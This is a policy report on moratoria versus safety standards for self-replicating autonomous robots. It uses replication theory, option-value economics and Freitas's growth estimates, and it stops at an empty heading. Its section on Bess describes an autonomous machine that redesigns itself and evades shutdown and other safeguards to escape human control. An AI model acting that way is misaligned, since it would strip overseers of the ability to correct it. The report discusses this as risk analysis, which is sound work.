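# Moratorium or Safety Standards for Self-Replicating, Physically Autonomous Robots

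## What the question is and which machines it concerns

A self-replicating robot is a machine that can build a working copy of itself. A physically autonomous robot can sense, decide and act in the world without a person directing each step. Engineers have built machines with a limited ability to copy themselves and others with considerable autonomy, but nobody has yet built one that has both abilities in full. Some people want a moratorium on such robots until their makers have shown that they are safe. Others would regulate them as governments regulate aircraft or factory machinery, through rules on design, testing and use, and would ban only the most dangerous combinations of abilities.

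The first view reflects a worry that people may not be able to learn to handle this danger by trial and error. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) points out that human attitudes to risk developed that way, through hazards that struck many times, such as epidemics, car accidents and the Chernobyl disaster. People survived each one and changed something afterwards. Trial and error fails if the first serious error may leave no one to learn from it. Building a robot that replicates without help looks like a possible error of this kind, because a fault in one machine could be copied into thousands before anyone noticed it.

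People who favour safety standards point to other dangerous machines that rules have made acceptable, usually aircraft. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American policy research organisation RAND, recommends designing robots for safety from the start, preferring specialised machines to general ones, setting mandatory security levels, and banning only combinations of capabilities that carry excessive risk.

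It is also possible to find out whether a machine can cause a catastrophe without trial and error. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked his colleagues whether an atomic explosion could start a nuclear reaction in the air's nitrogen and set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe found the reaction extremely unlikely, and more detailed calculations by Emil Konopinski agreed. The historian Michael Bess retells the episode in *Planet in Peril* (2022), including Bethe's remark that he felt completely certain at the first bomb test in 1945 that this would not happen. A pause on self-copying robots makes most sense if a similar calculation, or a safe experiment, could one day justify ending it.

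### The terms

A moratorium, or pause, stops the building or deployment of a class of technology, either for a set time or until stated conditions hold. The finding or event that ends it is called its exit condition. The best-known recent example is the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter also set a looser condition, that developers should go ahead with powerful systems only when confident that the effects would be good and the risks manageable. The magazine Reason (2023) objected that nobody has the nearly perfect foresight this requires. The same objection could be raised against any pause with a vague exit condition.

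A safety standard is a rule on how a maker must design, test or sell a machine, or on how an owner may use it, and a machine that complies may go on the market. A standard might, for example, limit the grip strength of a robot that lifts elderly patients. In February 2026 China's industry ministry published its first national framework of standards for humanoid robots, with safety and ethics as one of its six parts (Robotics and Automation News, 2026). A narrow ban forbids one use or one combination of abilities but otherwise permits the technology, as in "No civilian robot may carry a weapon." A moratorium differs from both because it holds back the whole class of machines, including well-designed ones that standards or a narrow ban would allow.

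Physical self-replication means that a machine, or a group of machines, builds a working copy of itself. A factory whose robots jointly built a second factory would qualify, even if no single robot could copy itself. Software self-copying means that an AI system installs a working copy of itself on another computer, with no new hardware. Computer viruses have long done something similar without any intelligence. People often confuse physical self-replication with software self-copying, but they are very different feats. *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, a 2025 technical paper, explains that a self-copying program duplicates its own description and relies on the computer running it for the machinery that produces the copy. Copying a robot also requires someone or something to make physical parts such as motors.

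Physical autonomy is the ability to sense, decide and act in the physical world without step-by-step direction. A driverless taxi has this ability, but a remote-controlled robot does not, however sophisticated its hardware. The idea predates its current name, "embodied AI", which *Embodied AI* (2025) describes as partly a marketing term for the next stage of traditional robotics, a field in which researchers have worked on safety for decades. That history strengthens the case for applying standards to autonomy, but it does much less for applying them to self-replication, where there is hardly any operating experience.

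A replicating system's closure is the share of its parts, materials, energy and instructions that it supplies for itself. A hobbyist's 3D printer that prints its own plastic brackets has low closure, because a person must buy the motors and electronics and assemble the printer.

Finally, an irreversible failure is one whose harm nobody can stop or repair at an acceptable cost once it has begun. A fatal crash is irreversible for the victim, but it does not count as an irreversible failure here because the operator can ground the fleet to prevent more crashes. An engineered microbe that escapes and establishes itself in the wild might count. The term is much broader than Bostrom's "existential risk", which would destroy intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. For example, it includes a pest that destroys the native fish of a single lake,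 even if the harm spreads no further.

### Von Neumann's scheme

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what a machine would need in order to reproduce, a question that raises a puzzle. To build a copy of itself, the machine needs a complete description of itself. But if the description is one of the machine's parts, it must contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

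Von Neumann escaped by using one description in two ways. The complexity scientist Hiroki Sayama, in *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, sets out the parts:

- a constructor, A, which reads an instruction tape I(X) and builds the object X that the tape describes;
- a copier, B, which duplicates the tape;
- a controller, C, which runs A and B in turn, attaches one copy of the tape to the new object and separates the two from the parent.

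In symbols, the constructor and the copier do this:

A + I(X) → A + I(X) + X

B + I(X) → B + 2 I(X)

Now write D for the whole machine, A + B + C, and give it the tape that describes D. The controller has A follow the tape, which produces a second D with no tape. It then has B copy the tape without interpreting it, and hands the copy to the newcomer:

D + I(D) → {D + I(D)} + {D + I(D)}

The regress never starts, because the tape describes only the machine, and the copier duplicates the tape. Some accounts, such as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), put copying before building, but the outcome is the same.

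Sayama requires that D be among the things A can build, a condition he writes "is by no means trivial". Von Neumann imagined automata "picking up parts and putting them together", with the parts lying ready in a kind of stockroom. For a physical robot, those parts include bearings, magnets and microchips, each with a long supply chain, so most of the engineering difficulty of self-replication lies in meeting a condition that the logic takes for granted. Closure measures how far the machine can do without supplied parts.

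The tape also affects safety. If the copier makes a mistake, the offspring builds from the faulty tape and passes the fault on, whereas damage to a machine's body is not inherited. Over many generations the machines can therefore drift away from the design that an inspector approved, unless each generation checks its tape against a reliable original. Ordinary product testing does not account for this drift because it assumes that later units are the same as the first.

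### Four cases

The term "self-replicating, physically autonomous robots" covers machines that have little in common, and people often apply arguments about one kind to another. Bess compares a thermostat, bacteria in a laboratory dish, and the influenza of 1918. The thermostat runs by itself but does not multiply. The bacteria multiply, but only as much as their keepers' supply of nutrients allows. The influenza multiplied outside anyone's control and killed 50 million people.

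Case A is a robot that assembles copies of itself from modules that people supply. A modest version exists. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, Columbia University, October 2026) describes a robot of five identical magnetic modules that gathered five spare modules and released them as a second robot. A person steered the parent to each spare. The team reports one success for each of its two designs and has not yet tested whether an offspring can reproduce. The modules came with motors, batteries and processors inside, so closure is close to zero, and the process stops when the spares run out.

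Case B is an automated factory that makes most of its own parts but needs chips or certain materials from outside. In 1980, a summer study for NASA produced a design for a factory on the Moon that would refine lunar soil, cast most of its own components and build further factories. Its designers thought it might be practical to ship the microchips from Earth, and compared them to vitamins. No such factory exists. Zhang and colleagues write that reproduction in purely electromechanical systems has so far been largely confined to simulation or to structured, partly scaffolded settings, and a factory that copies itself would be far beyond those. Case B resembles the bacteria in the dish. The factories could in principle multiply exponentially, but whoever controls the supply of chips could control their growth, and a regulator could require designs to keep that dependence.

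Case C is a large fleet of general-purpose robots that run on one AI model. The robots do not copy themselves, and people build them in ordinary factories. The danger is that, because they share a model, one flaw or intrusion could reach every robot at about the same time. Vermeer and colleagues warn that a single software update may be enough to make millions of robots serve an adversary. *Embodied AI* adds that robots that improve through software face fewer human bottlenecks, which could leave policymakers less time to act.

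In late 2026, only parts of case C exist. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, which uses figures from the middle of the year, describes driverless cars that carry passengers across cities on demand, humanoid robots that walk over uneven ground, and "foundation models", which are large general-purpose AI models for controlling robots. The robots themselves still lack generality. The cars run in fleets, but they only drive. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026) reports that humanoids show promise for specialised industrial and healthcare roles, and that the pace of further progress depends partly on the supply of good training data. It would still be rash to treat case C as remote, because it needs no new principle, only better models and more robots.

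Case D is a foraging replicator, which takes its materials and energy from the open environment. No such machine exists, and even the Columbia robot needs finished modules. Bostrom described the extreme version, a robot the size of a bacterium that feeds on dirt or other organic matter and could consume the biosphere. He also listed ways for careful engineers to prevent an accident, which correspond closely to von Neumann's parts. They could make the replicator depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, so that the open environment could not serve as its stockroom. They could also seal it in, arrange the instructions so that almost any copying error produces a machine that doesn't work, or avoid self-replication altogether. Bostrom therefore worried less about accidents than about malice, since someone who wanted a catastrophe would leave the safeguards out. Such a person would presumably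 ignore a moratorium too.

### Bess's argument for deferral

Bess is one of the clearest writers arguing for delay, but his argument concerns a different machine from the one a reader might expect. In *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*, he imagines an android with human-level intelligence and human-like motives. It looks for ways to improve itself, as people do when they exercise or study, and redesigns its own body and software. Each improvement makes the android better at redesign, so the next round goes faster, and within weeks its makers no longer recognise it.

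This leads Bess to what he calls "the paradox of autonomous intelligent agency". People would have designed such beings, yet the beings could break completely free of human control. Nobody could know what they were like before creating and dealing with them, and by then it would be much too late if things went badly.

Bess argues that a genuinely autonomous machine will sooner or later find a way around any safeguard its designers build in, whether a shutdown program, a fixed morality or something like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. People can control a machine that lacks genuine autonomy, but it will be a limited tool. Following the precautionary principle, Bess would therefore defer genuinely autonomous machines indefinitely, until "we are completely certain that they would not prove harmful".

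The dilemma assumes the point in dispute, that any machine able to think for itself will also want to escape correction. Bess himself has written favourably of a design meant to combine autonomy with human control. The summary of Bess (2022) in *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents* describes the AI researcher Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but can never be fully sure what those preferences are, and credits it with restoring ultimate control to human overseers. This does not show that Russell's design would work, but if it might, then autonomy and control are not strict alternatives, and research on safer designs is worthwhile.

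A worse problem is that the exit condition can never be met. Bess requires complete certainty that the beings are harmless, but also holds that nobody can learn what they are like without creating them. The pause is therefore a permanent ban, and it needs a defence as one, including some account of what people would give up. The physicists of 1942 could be confident without a trial because they had a theory of the reaction they feared, but Bess offers no comparable theory of minds.

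The argument also doesn't apply to most of the four cases. The Columbia robot does what its operator tells it. An automated factory could be an entirely rigid mechanism, and by Bess's own reasoning people can keep control of rigid mechanisms. The argument applies to Case C only if the model that runs the fleet becomes the kind of independent agent Bess describes. A foraging replicator might have no mind at all and would still be dangerous.

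*Planet in Peril* has the more relevant argument for that last machine, about growth and odds. Bess imagines a business deal that pays a million dollars if it succeeds and kills the investor's whole family if it fails. Some people might accept a one-in-a-trillion chance of failure, but most would refuse a chance of one in 20. He thinks that odds nearer to one in a hundred than to one in a trillion call for a special kind of caution, and he applies this to fossil fuels, nuclear technology, synthetic biology and advanced AI. He does not list mechanical replicators, and he reports that experts examined the microscopic kind and dismissed the danger as vanishingly improbable or downright impossible.

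## When theory says an irreversible risk justifies waiting

Bess demands complete certainty, whereas economists who study irreversible decisions ask what people would learn by waiting, how they could use that knowledge, and what they would lose by delaying. Their theory can justify a pause even on a machine that is very probably safe, but it can also show that a pause would achieve nothing.

### The value of keeping a choice open

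The theory began with decisions about whether to develop wilderness. Suppose a government can flood a valley to build a dam, and its best estimate is that the dam is worth slightly more than the valley. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits favours building. But in ten years the government may learn that the valley is worth far more than anyone thought, and if it has already built the dam, it can't get the valley back. If it waits and learns that the valley is nothing special, it can still build. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that this asymmetry gives preservation an extra value that the ordinary comparison misses. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Both results apply even to a government that isn't averse to risk and cares only about average outcomes. It should still be more reluctant to build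 if it expects to learn something by waiting.

Economists call the extra value option value, or quasi-option value to distinguish it from an older idea with the same name. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If engineers could cheaply remove the dam, the government could build it now and remove it if it proved a mistake. If nobody is going to study the valley, the government will know no more after waiting ten years than it does today.

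Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole. He also found that some of the results change when development can be partial, which matters here because people can introduce most robots a few at a time.

### A worked example

Suppose a government must decide whether to allow a new self-replicating robot. If the design is safe, deployment brings a benefit B. If it is unsafe, deployment brings a loss L that nobody can undo. The chance that it is unsafe is p. Deploying today is therefore worth, on average:

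(1 − p)B − pL

The government could instead wait a year while engineers test the design. Waiting multiplies all later values by d, a number slightly below 1, because people get the benefits later. If the design is unsafe, the tests expose the fault with chance q, and the government then never deploys it. To keep things simple, the tests never condemn a safe design. Waiting is worth:

d[(1 − p)B − p(1 − q)L]

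A little algebra shows that waiting beats deploying today if:

pL[1 − d(1 − q)] > (1 − d)(1 − p)B

If a robot has a 1% chance of being unsafe (p = 0.01) and a year's delay reduces later values by 5% (d = 0.95), then with perfect tests (q = 1) waiting is better once the loss exceeds about five times the benefit. With tests that catch one unsafe design in five (q = 0.2), the loss must exceed about 21 times the benefit.

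Suppose B is 100 and L is 1,000. Deploying today is worth 99 − 10 = 89. Waiting for perfect tests is worth 0.95 × 99, or about 94, so the government should wait, even though the robot is 99% likely to be safe and deploying it today has a positive expected value. Waiting for weak tests is worth only 0.95 × (99 − 8), or about 86, so the government should deploy today.

If the tests reveal nothing (q = 0), waiting beats immediate deployment only when L is above 99B. At that point deployment is expected to do more harm than good, so the government should refuse the robot outright. With weak tests, if L is above about 124B, deployment is expected to do more harm than good even after the robot passes, so passing could not justify its release.

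Assuming perfect tests, two changes to the example each raise the threshold substantially. If the owner can halt a failure after 5% of the damage, deploying today risks only 0.05L, and the threshold rises from about 5B to about 99B. If nobody can halt a failure, but there is a 50% chance that someone else will deploy an unsafe design during the pause, the pause prevents only half of the expected loss, and the threshold rises from about 5B to about 10B.

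| Situation, with p = 0.01 and d = 0.95 a year | Waiting beats deploying today if L exceeds about |
|---|---|
| Perfect tests | 5B |
| Perfect tests, but an even chance that someone else deploys an unsafe design | 10B |
| Tests that catch one unsafe design in five | 21B |
| Perfect tests that take ten years | 40B |
| Perfect tests, but the owner can halt a failure at 5% of the loss | 99B |
| Tests that reveal nothing | 99B |

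The two 99s match only because the yearly cost of delay and the halted share of the loss are both 5%. A good way of stopping the machine weakens the case for a pause more than a rival does. The ten-year row shows that the length of the pause matters too. A pause that never ends has d = 0, so its threshold is 99B however good the tests are.

The example depends on estimates of p and q, which nobody can make with any confidence for a foraging replicator. It is therefore more useful for showing which facts matter than for deciding whether to wait.

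### When the prospect of learning calls for less caution

*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) shows that expecting to learn more about a risk is often not a reason to be more careful now. In its model, people consume a product that may be toxic. Some of what they consume stays in the environment, and the eventual damage depends on the accumulated amount. The model compares two societies that have the same beliefs about the danger, but only one expects scientists to report on it before the next period. The comparison shows whether that society should consume less today.

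The society that expects news can cut back if the product turns out to be toxic and carry on if it doesn't. This makes it better off on average, so it has less reason to economise now. But the news also makes its future less predictable, since a bad report would force a sharp cut, and cautious people economise now to prepare for that.

Which effect is stronger depends on people's preferences. Risk aversion is a dislike of gambles, and prudence is the tendency to save more when the future becomes less certain. If v is the utility that people get from consumption, economists measure risk aversion by A = −v″/v′ and prudence by P = −v‴/v″. Gollier and colleagues show that better information justifies lower consumption today only if P is at least 2A. In a common family of utility functions, where a single number γ stands for risk aversion relative to wealth, A is γ/x and P is (γ + 1)/x at consumption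 x, so the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for caution, but not always enough to justify waiting. In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, better information cuts today's consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 if people cannot undo their past releases. With γ = 2 and no irreversibility, better information raises today's consumption. With irreversibility added, slightly better information can lower consumption at one point and raise it at another.

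This is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who considered a different kind of decision. Flooding the valley closes off a future choice, whereas using the toxic product also adds to a growing stock of danger that people can partly offset later. Releasing a foraging replicator looks much more like flooding the valley. A large fleet of robots on one AI model (case C) is closer to the toxic product, because the danger grows with the number in service and the owner can withdraw some of them. For those fleets, the expectation that scientists will know more in five years is by itself a weak reason to slow down now.

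### Gradual use or a full stop

Several recent models deal with technologies that could transform the economy and also cause a disaster. AI was the motivating example, but most of the reasoning also applies to robots.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology has disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to its capability at that point, and some of those sectors cannot switch back to the old one. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

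The best path is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up late. In the main example, there is a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, in which case the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors would then be unable to abandon the technology. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that the technology is disastrous falls from 20% to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8%.

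A better technology should spread more slowly because its potential damage grows along with its capability, while a short delay takes little from a future that will be very rich anyway. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, however, faster growth justifies quicker adoption.

The example starts with a full stop, even though the argument sounds like one for gradual use. With these numbers, Acemoglu and Lensman's formula gives no adoption in any sector for roughly the first 18 years in the slow-growth case and the first nine in the fast-growth case. This is partly an artefact of the example, in which the two technologies start out equally good, so an early switch would gain nothing.

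Private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. Acemoglu and Lensman show that governments can improve on this with a "regulatory sandbox", in which sectors with low potential damage choose freely and the others must wait until a set date to adopt. For robots, this might mean allowing a new machine in warehouses while keeping it off farmland and out of forests. In this report's terms, the sandbox is a temporary narrow ban within a system of standards. The sandbox works in the model because damage stays in the sectors that adopted the technology. That may be a fair assumption for a factory that depends on supplied chips, but a foraging replicator would spread beyond the sector that adopted it.

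In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) leaves out learning and asks how much risk faster growth is worth. In the simpler of two models, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a constant yearly chance of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the risk. In the United States, a year of life is now worth about six years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 2%, the ratio is 5, which is already below six, so society should stop at once.

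If the yearly risk is 1%, the ratio is 10 and society should continue for a time that depends on γ, which here measures how quickly the benefit of extra wealth declines. With γ = 1, society should continue for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. With γ = 2, it should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", so the interesting result is how much the answer varies.

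In the other model, the danger is a single gamble. With γ = 2, society should accept at most a 4.9% chance of extinction in return for 10% growth, and at most 7.1% for immediate infinite consumption. If the technology also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise to about 30%. Self-copying factories would mostly make goods cheaper, so the lower limits seem more relevant to them unless someone shows that they would also save many lives.

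Nobody in Jones's models learns anything, so the only choices are to use the technology or to stop. Jones does say that delay may be best while safety work can still reduce the risk. Tom Houlden (2024) added the option of a pause in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, and after a correction to the code in August 2025, a pause was optimal in some cases. Jones's results are also in tension with the toxic-product model. Jones favors caution when γ is 2 or above, but at those values Gollier and colleagues find that expected learning, taken alone, calls for less caution.

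Nick Bostrom, who warned in 2002 about replicators that could consume the biosphere, has developed the most detailed recent model of timing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares launching an AI vastly more intelligent than humans to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He considers only the interests of people now alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If a successful launch would extend this to 1,400 years, as he supposes, launching immediately raises life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone exceeds 97%.

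If safety work reduces the danger over time, some delay may be worthwhile. Let p₀ be the initial chance of catastrophe and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The best delay in Bostrom's basic model is:

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the formula gives a delay of about nine years. If the risk halves every year, four years are enough. If it falls by only 1% a year, the formula gives a negative delay, which means launching immediately, because people would die of other causes faster than the launch became safer.

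These figures don't transfer to robots. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the 1,400-year lives, which robot factories don't offer. If success added only 20 years of life, the acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 33%. The figures also count only people now alive, and Bostrom notes that very long delays can be justified for someone who also counts future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who reads the paper as a case for rushing ahead, calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

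Bostrom's argument about when to pause is more useful here. He expects safety to improve very quickly for some weeks or months once a system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself and not just its predecessors. After that, he expects slower progress. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to move fast until the system works and then pause for months or a few years before wide deployment. An automated factory could suit this plan, since engineers could build one, withhold its chips and study it. The plan is much less attractive for a foraging replicator, because building the first working copy might itself cause the accident.

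### Precaution when nobody knows the odds

Regulators rarely have the numbers that these models require. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, proposes a looser rule, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under it, regulators who don't know how large or likely an irreversible harm is should buy an "option" to prevent it later. In practice, according to *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018), society pays a premium to freeze the status quo while it gathers information. The principle turns Arrow and Fisher's reasoning into a legal one, and it allows critics to object that a particular premium is too high.

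The principle needs some limit on what counts as irreversible. Sunstein points out in *Irreversibility* (2010) that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time doesn't run backwards. He distinguishes the value of staying flexible from the particular harm of losing something unique. A burnt-out warehouse is easy to replace, but a lake's native fish are unique, and their loss would matter even if it closed off no future decision that anyone cared about.

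The ruin argument is much stricter. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) hold that nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe harm to global health or the global environment without scientific near-certainty that it is safe. The New England Complex Systems Institute, where some of them work, treats ruin as infinitely harmful, so even large and likely benefits cannot outweigh a small chance of it. Small risks also accumulate when repeated. A 1% chance of ruin each year becomes a chance of about 63% over a century.

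According to the University of East Anglia, where the philosopher Rupert Read taught, this strict rule covers only risks that are systemic rather than local and "fat-tailed", meaning that extreme outcomes are unpredictable and hard to mitigate. It was made for risks such as a foraging replicator that could spread across continents. It does not cover a robot that crushes a worker's hand or a factory that stops when its chips run out.

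In the worked example, the ruin argument amounts to making L infinite. Waiting then always beats deploying, but so does never deploying, because any imperfect test leaves some chance of an infinite loss. The term "near-certainty" softens this but sets no threshold for a regulator to apply. If self-copying machines had even a tiny chance of saving humanity from some other disaster, refusing them would also risk an infinite loss, and comparing expected losses could not settle the choice.

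Critics also object that the argument is too easy to invoke. The Parrott Lab, a crop-science group at the University of Georgia, says the case against genetically modified crops ignores biological reality and rests on an unlikely chain of events, in which genes from one crop make others so desirable that farmers everywhere plant the same variety, then a disease destroys it and people starve. This is a fair warning for the debate about robots. Anyone who invokes ruin should first show by calculation that the machine could multiply fast enough, and on common enough materials, to cause it.

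### What delay costs and what use can teach

Delaying a technology can also lead to deaths. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and a technology that would have saved some of them cannot help if it arrives after they die. Precaution can also be irreversible in more ordinary ways. Gollier and colleagues cite Charles Kolstad's work on pollution controls, where a society cannot quickly recover its investment if the pollution proves harmless. A long robot moratorium could similarly break up research teams and close factories that would take years to rebuild.

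This objection is much stronger against a broad moratorium than against a narrow ban. A pause on all autonomous robots would delay machines that do dangerous work or drive more safely than people, and its supporters would have to count the deaths those machines would have prevented. A pause on foraging replicators would sacrifice very little by comparison, because no essential service needs them.

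The other objection is that people often learn more from using a machine than from waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge about the danger arrives at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology. This assumption may make waiting look better than it is. They acknowledge that early use might teach people about misuse, which might justify experiments in a few sectors.

The worked example can include such an experiment. Suppose again that B is 100 and L is 1,000, and that a pause would produce only the weak tests. A year's trial at 1% of full scale would reveal for certain whether the design is safe, and an unsafe design would cause 1% of the full loss. The trial is worth about 94, after subtracting 0.1 for the expected damage, compared with 89 for immediate deployment and about 86 for the pause.

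But if a single escaped robot could cause the entire loss, the trial would be as risky as full deployment and worth only 84. The option of running small trials is therefore a strong argument against a moratorium on machines whose damage grows with their number, but a very weak one for machines that could multiply after escaping. Engineers could still run a trial of a foraging replicator if they made it depend on a chemical not found in nature and were sure the dependence would hold.

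Some economists would go further and allow the technology, but hold its makers liable for any harm. Joshua Gans finds that rules applied after the fact, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. Liability is a sensible way to handle robot accidents, which are usually small enough for an insurer to cover. It deters much less when the possible loss exceeds the maker's assets, and it is useless if no one survives to sue.

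A government can also keep its options open without a moratorium. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, call for "radical efforts to maximize optionality" in regulating transformative AI. For robots, a government might acquire the power to cut off a factory's chip supply, or require makers to keep a register of every copy. Either step could make a failure easier to halt. In the worked example, halting a failure at 5% of the full loss raised the threshold for waiting from about 5B to about 99B.

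### Five conditions for a pause

Taken together, these arguments support a moratorium when all of the following hold.

1. The possible loss is irreversible, and large compared with the benefit. Foraging replicators plausibly meet this condition. Robots assembled from supplied modules don't, and automated factories meet it only if they could carry on after their suppliers cut them off.

2. People will learn something useful during the pause. Its supporters should be able to name the experiment or calculation, and somebody has to pay for it. A moratorium that also forbids the relevant research pushes q towards zero and defeats its own purpose.

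3. There is no safer or cheaper way to learn the same thing. If a sealed laboratory, a simulation or a small trial would answer the question, regulators should require that and let the rest of the industry continue.

4. Enough developers comply. This is hard to arrange, and Gollier and Treich (2003) explain why precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge by themselves in a competitive economy. Compliance needn't be perfect. In the worked example, if the loss is 20 times the benefit, a pause with perfect tests still pays until the chance that someone else deploys an unsafe design reaches about three in four. That assumes the pause doesn't make such a deployment more likely. Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could drive work underground, into military programmes, or to less scrupulous developers. He finds it less worrying when a developer with a clear lead pauses voluntarily, since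 that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

5. The pause has an exit condition that someone could actually meet. A fixed date is simple, but it ignores what the tests show. In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the best plan is a policy that releases the system sooner if it keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. His imaginary tests can pick out a terrible system but can barely tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, so regulators would also have to decide in advance how much remaining risk they will accept. For an automated factory, the exit condition might be that independent engineers cut off the chips in a series of trials, without warning, and the factory stops making copies every time.

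## Calculations of how fast self-copying machines could multiply

The ruin argument depends on how fast a machine could multiply. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, first tried to calculate this systematically in April 2000, for microscopic robots that eat living things. Twenty years earlier he had worked on NASA's design for a lunar factory, which would have copied itself much more slowly. Other researchers have recently made similar estimates for robot factories on Earth. All these estimates use the same arithmetic of growth and differ mostly in how long one copy takes and what eventually limits growth.

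### The growth formulas

Suppose machines with a total mass of M₀ start copying themselves. If every new part goes to work as soon as it exists, the mass after a time t is:

M(t) = M₀ e^(t/τ)

Here τ is the time the machines would need to make their own mass if nothing they built helped them. Since the new parts do help, the mass doubles in only about 0.69τ. Usually, though, half a robot is no use, and a copy can't start work until it is complete. Growth is then slower:

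M(t) = M₀ 2^(t/T)

If a copy must be complete before it can start making others, the number of machines doubles in T, the time a machine takes to finish one copy. A machine that can make its own mass in 100 days would then double every 100 days. If new parts can add to production as soon as they are made, the total mass of machinery doubles every 69 days.

With either formula, 1,000 robots become about a million after ten doublings and about a billion after 20. Reaching a billion takes 20 years if they double every year, but only 20 months if they double every month.

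Machines also wear out. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) includes this in a model of humanoid robots. If each working robot contributes to new ones at a rate r, and robots retire at a rate δ, the population grows at a rate of r − δ. Without human help, it grows only if r is larger than δ, so an average robot must contribute more than one new robot over its working life. A robot that lasts five years would have to contribute more than a fifth of a new robot each year. In the full model, r can also change with the number of robots, so a fleet might have to reach a certain size before it could sustain itself.

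### Replicators that eat the biosphere

*Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) considers the most extreme form of foraging replicator. The hypothetical robot has about 70 million atoms and a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kg, and it copies itself in 100 seconds, compared with 15 to 20 minutes for the fastest bacteria.

Living things contain enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kg of such robots. To reach that mass from a single robot, the population must grow by a factor of about 7 × 10³², whose natural logarithm is about 76. If each robot builds its own mass in 100 seconds and new parts start working as soon as they are made, the robots convert the whole biosphere in 76 × 100 = 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours. If each copy must be complete before it starts working, they need 109 doublings, which takes about three hours.

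This assumes that nothing else limits growth, but Freitas also worked out what would. One limit is the time replicators take to reach their food. If they drift on the wind at 10 metres a second, they need about a month to spread around the world from a single place, six hours from 10,000 evenly spaced sites, and 40 minutes from a million. An accident in one laboratory therefore couldn't destroy the biosphere in two hours, but a determined attacker could get around this limit by releasing replicators at many sites. Growth is also much slower than exponential if only the robots at the edge of a colony can reach food.

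The robots also need the right elements. Living things contain plenty of carbon but very little sulphur, which makes up 4% to 8% of the robot designs Freitas used and only 0.2% of a human body. Waiting for enough sulphur could make each copy take up to 41 times as long, or about three and a half days instead of two hours. A better design might need less sulphur.

Freitas worried more about living things than about rocks because plants and animals supply both carbon and fuel, while rocks contain very little usable energy. But the robots' diamond-like material stores more energy than most of their food does, so chemical energy alone might not be enough to convert all of that food into robots.

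Heat is the strictest of these limits. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of robots would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times the energy in a kilogram of wood. If the robots multiplied slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would take about 20 months to consume the biosphere. He chose 4°C because climate scientists at the time would have noticed that much warming immediately.

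The robots could take less than 20 months, but multiplying faster would make the Earth hotter. On Freitas's figures, they could complete their last doubling in about 12 days if the surface reached the boiling point of water. He argues that fast replicators would be detectable by their heat and that slow ones would leave time for a defence. To outpace the regrowth of plants, replicators would have to consume somewhere between 0.4% and 10% of the world's living matter each year, which very slow ones might not do.

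But the heat becomes noticeable worldwide only when there are a great many robots. In one of Freitas's examples, which allows somewhat more warming, the robots multiply at full speed until they weigh 50 million tonnes in total, when heat begins to slow them down. By his formula, well-scattered robots could reach that weight in under two hours. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months. Defenders would have those months to act, but they would face an enormous population unless they had spotted the first hot patches from space.

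The heat limit also depends on how much energy the robots waste as heat. If they released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling could take about 1,000 seconds without boiling any water. Freitas knew of no design that could be that efficient, and he thought robots able to digest every kind of living thing would probably be wasteful.

### The airborne case

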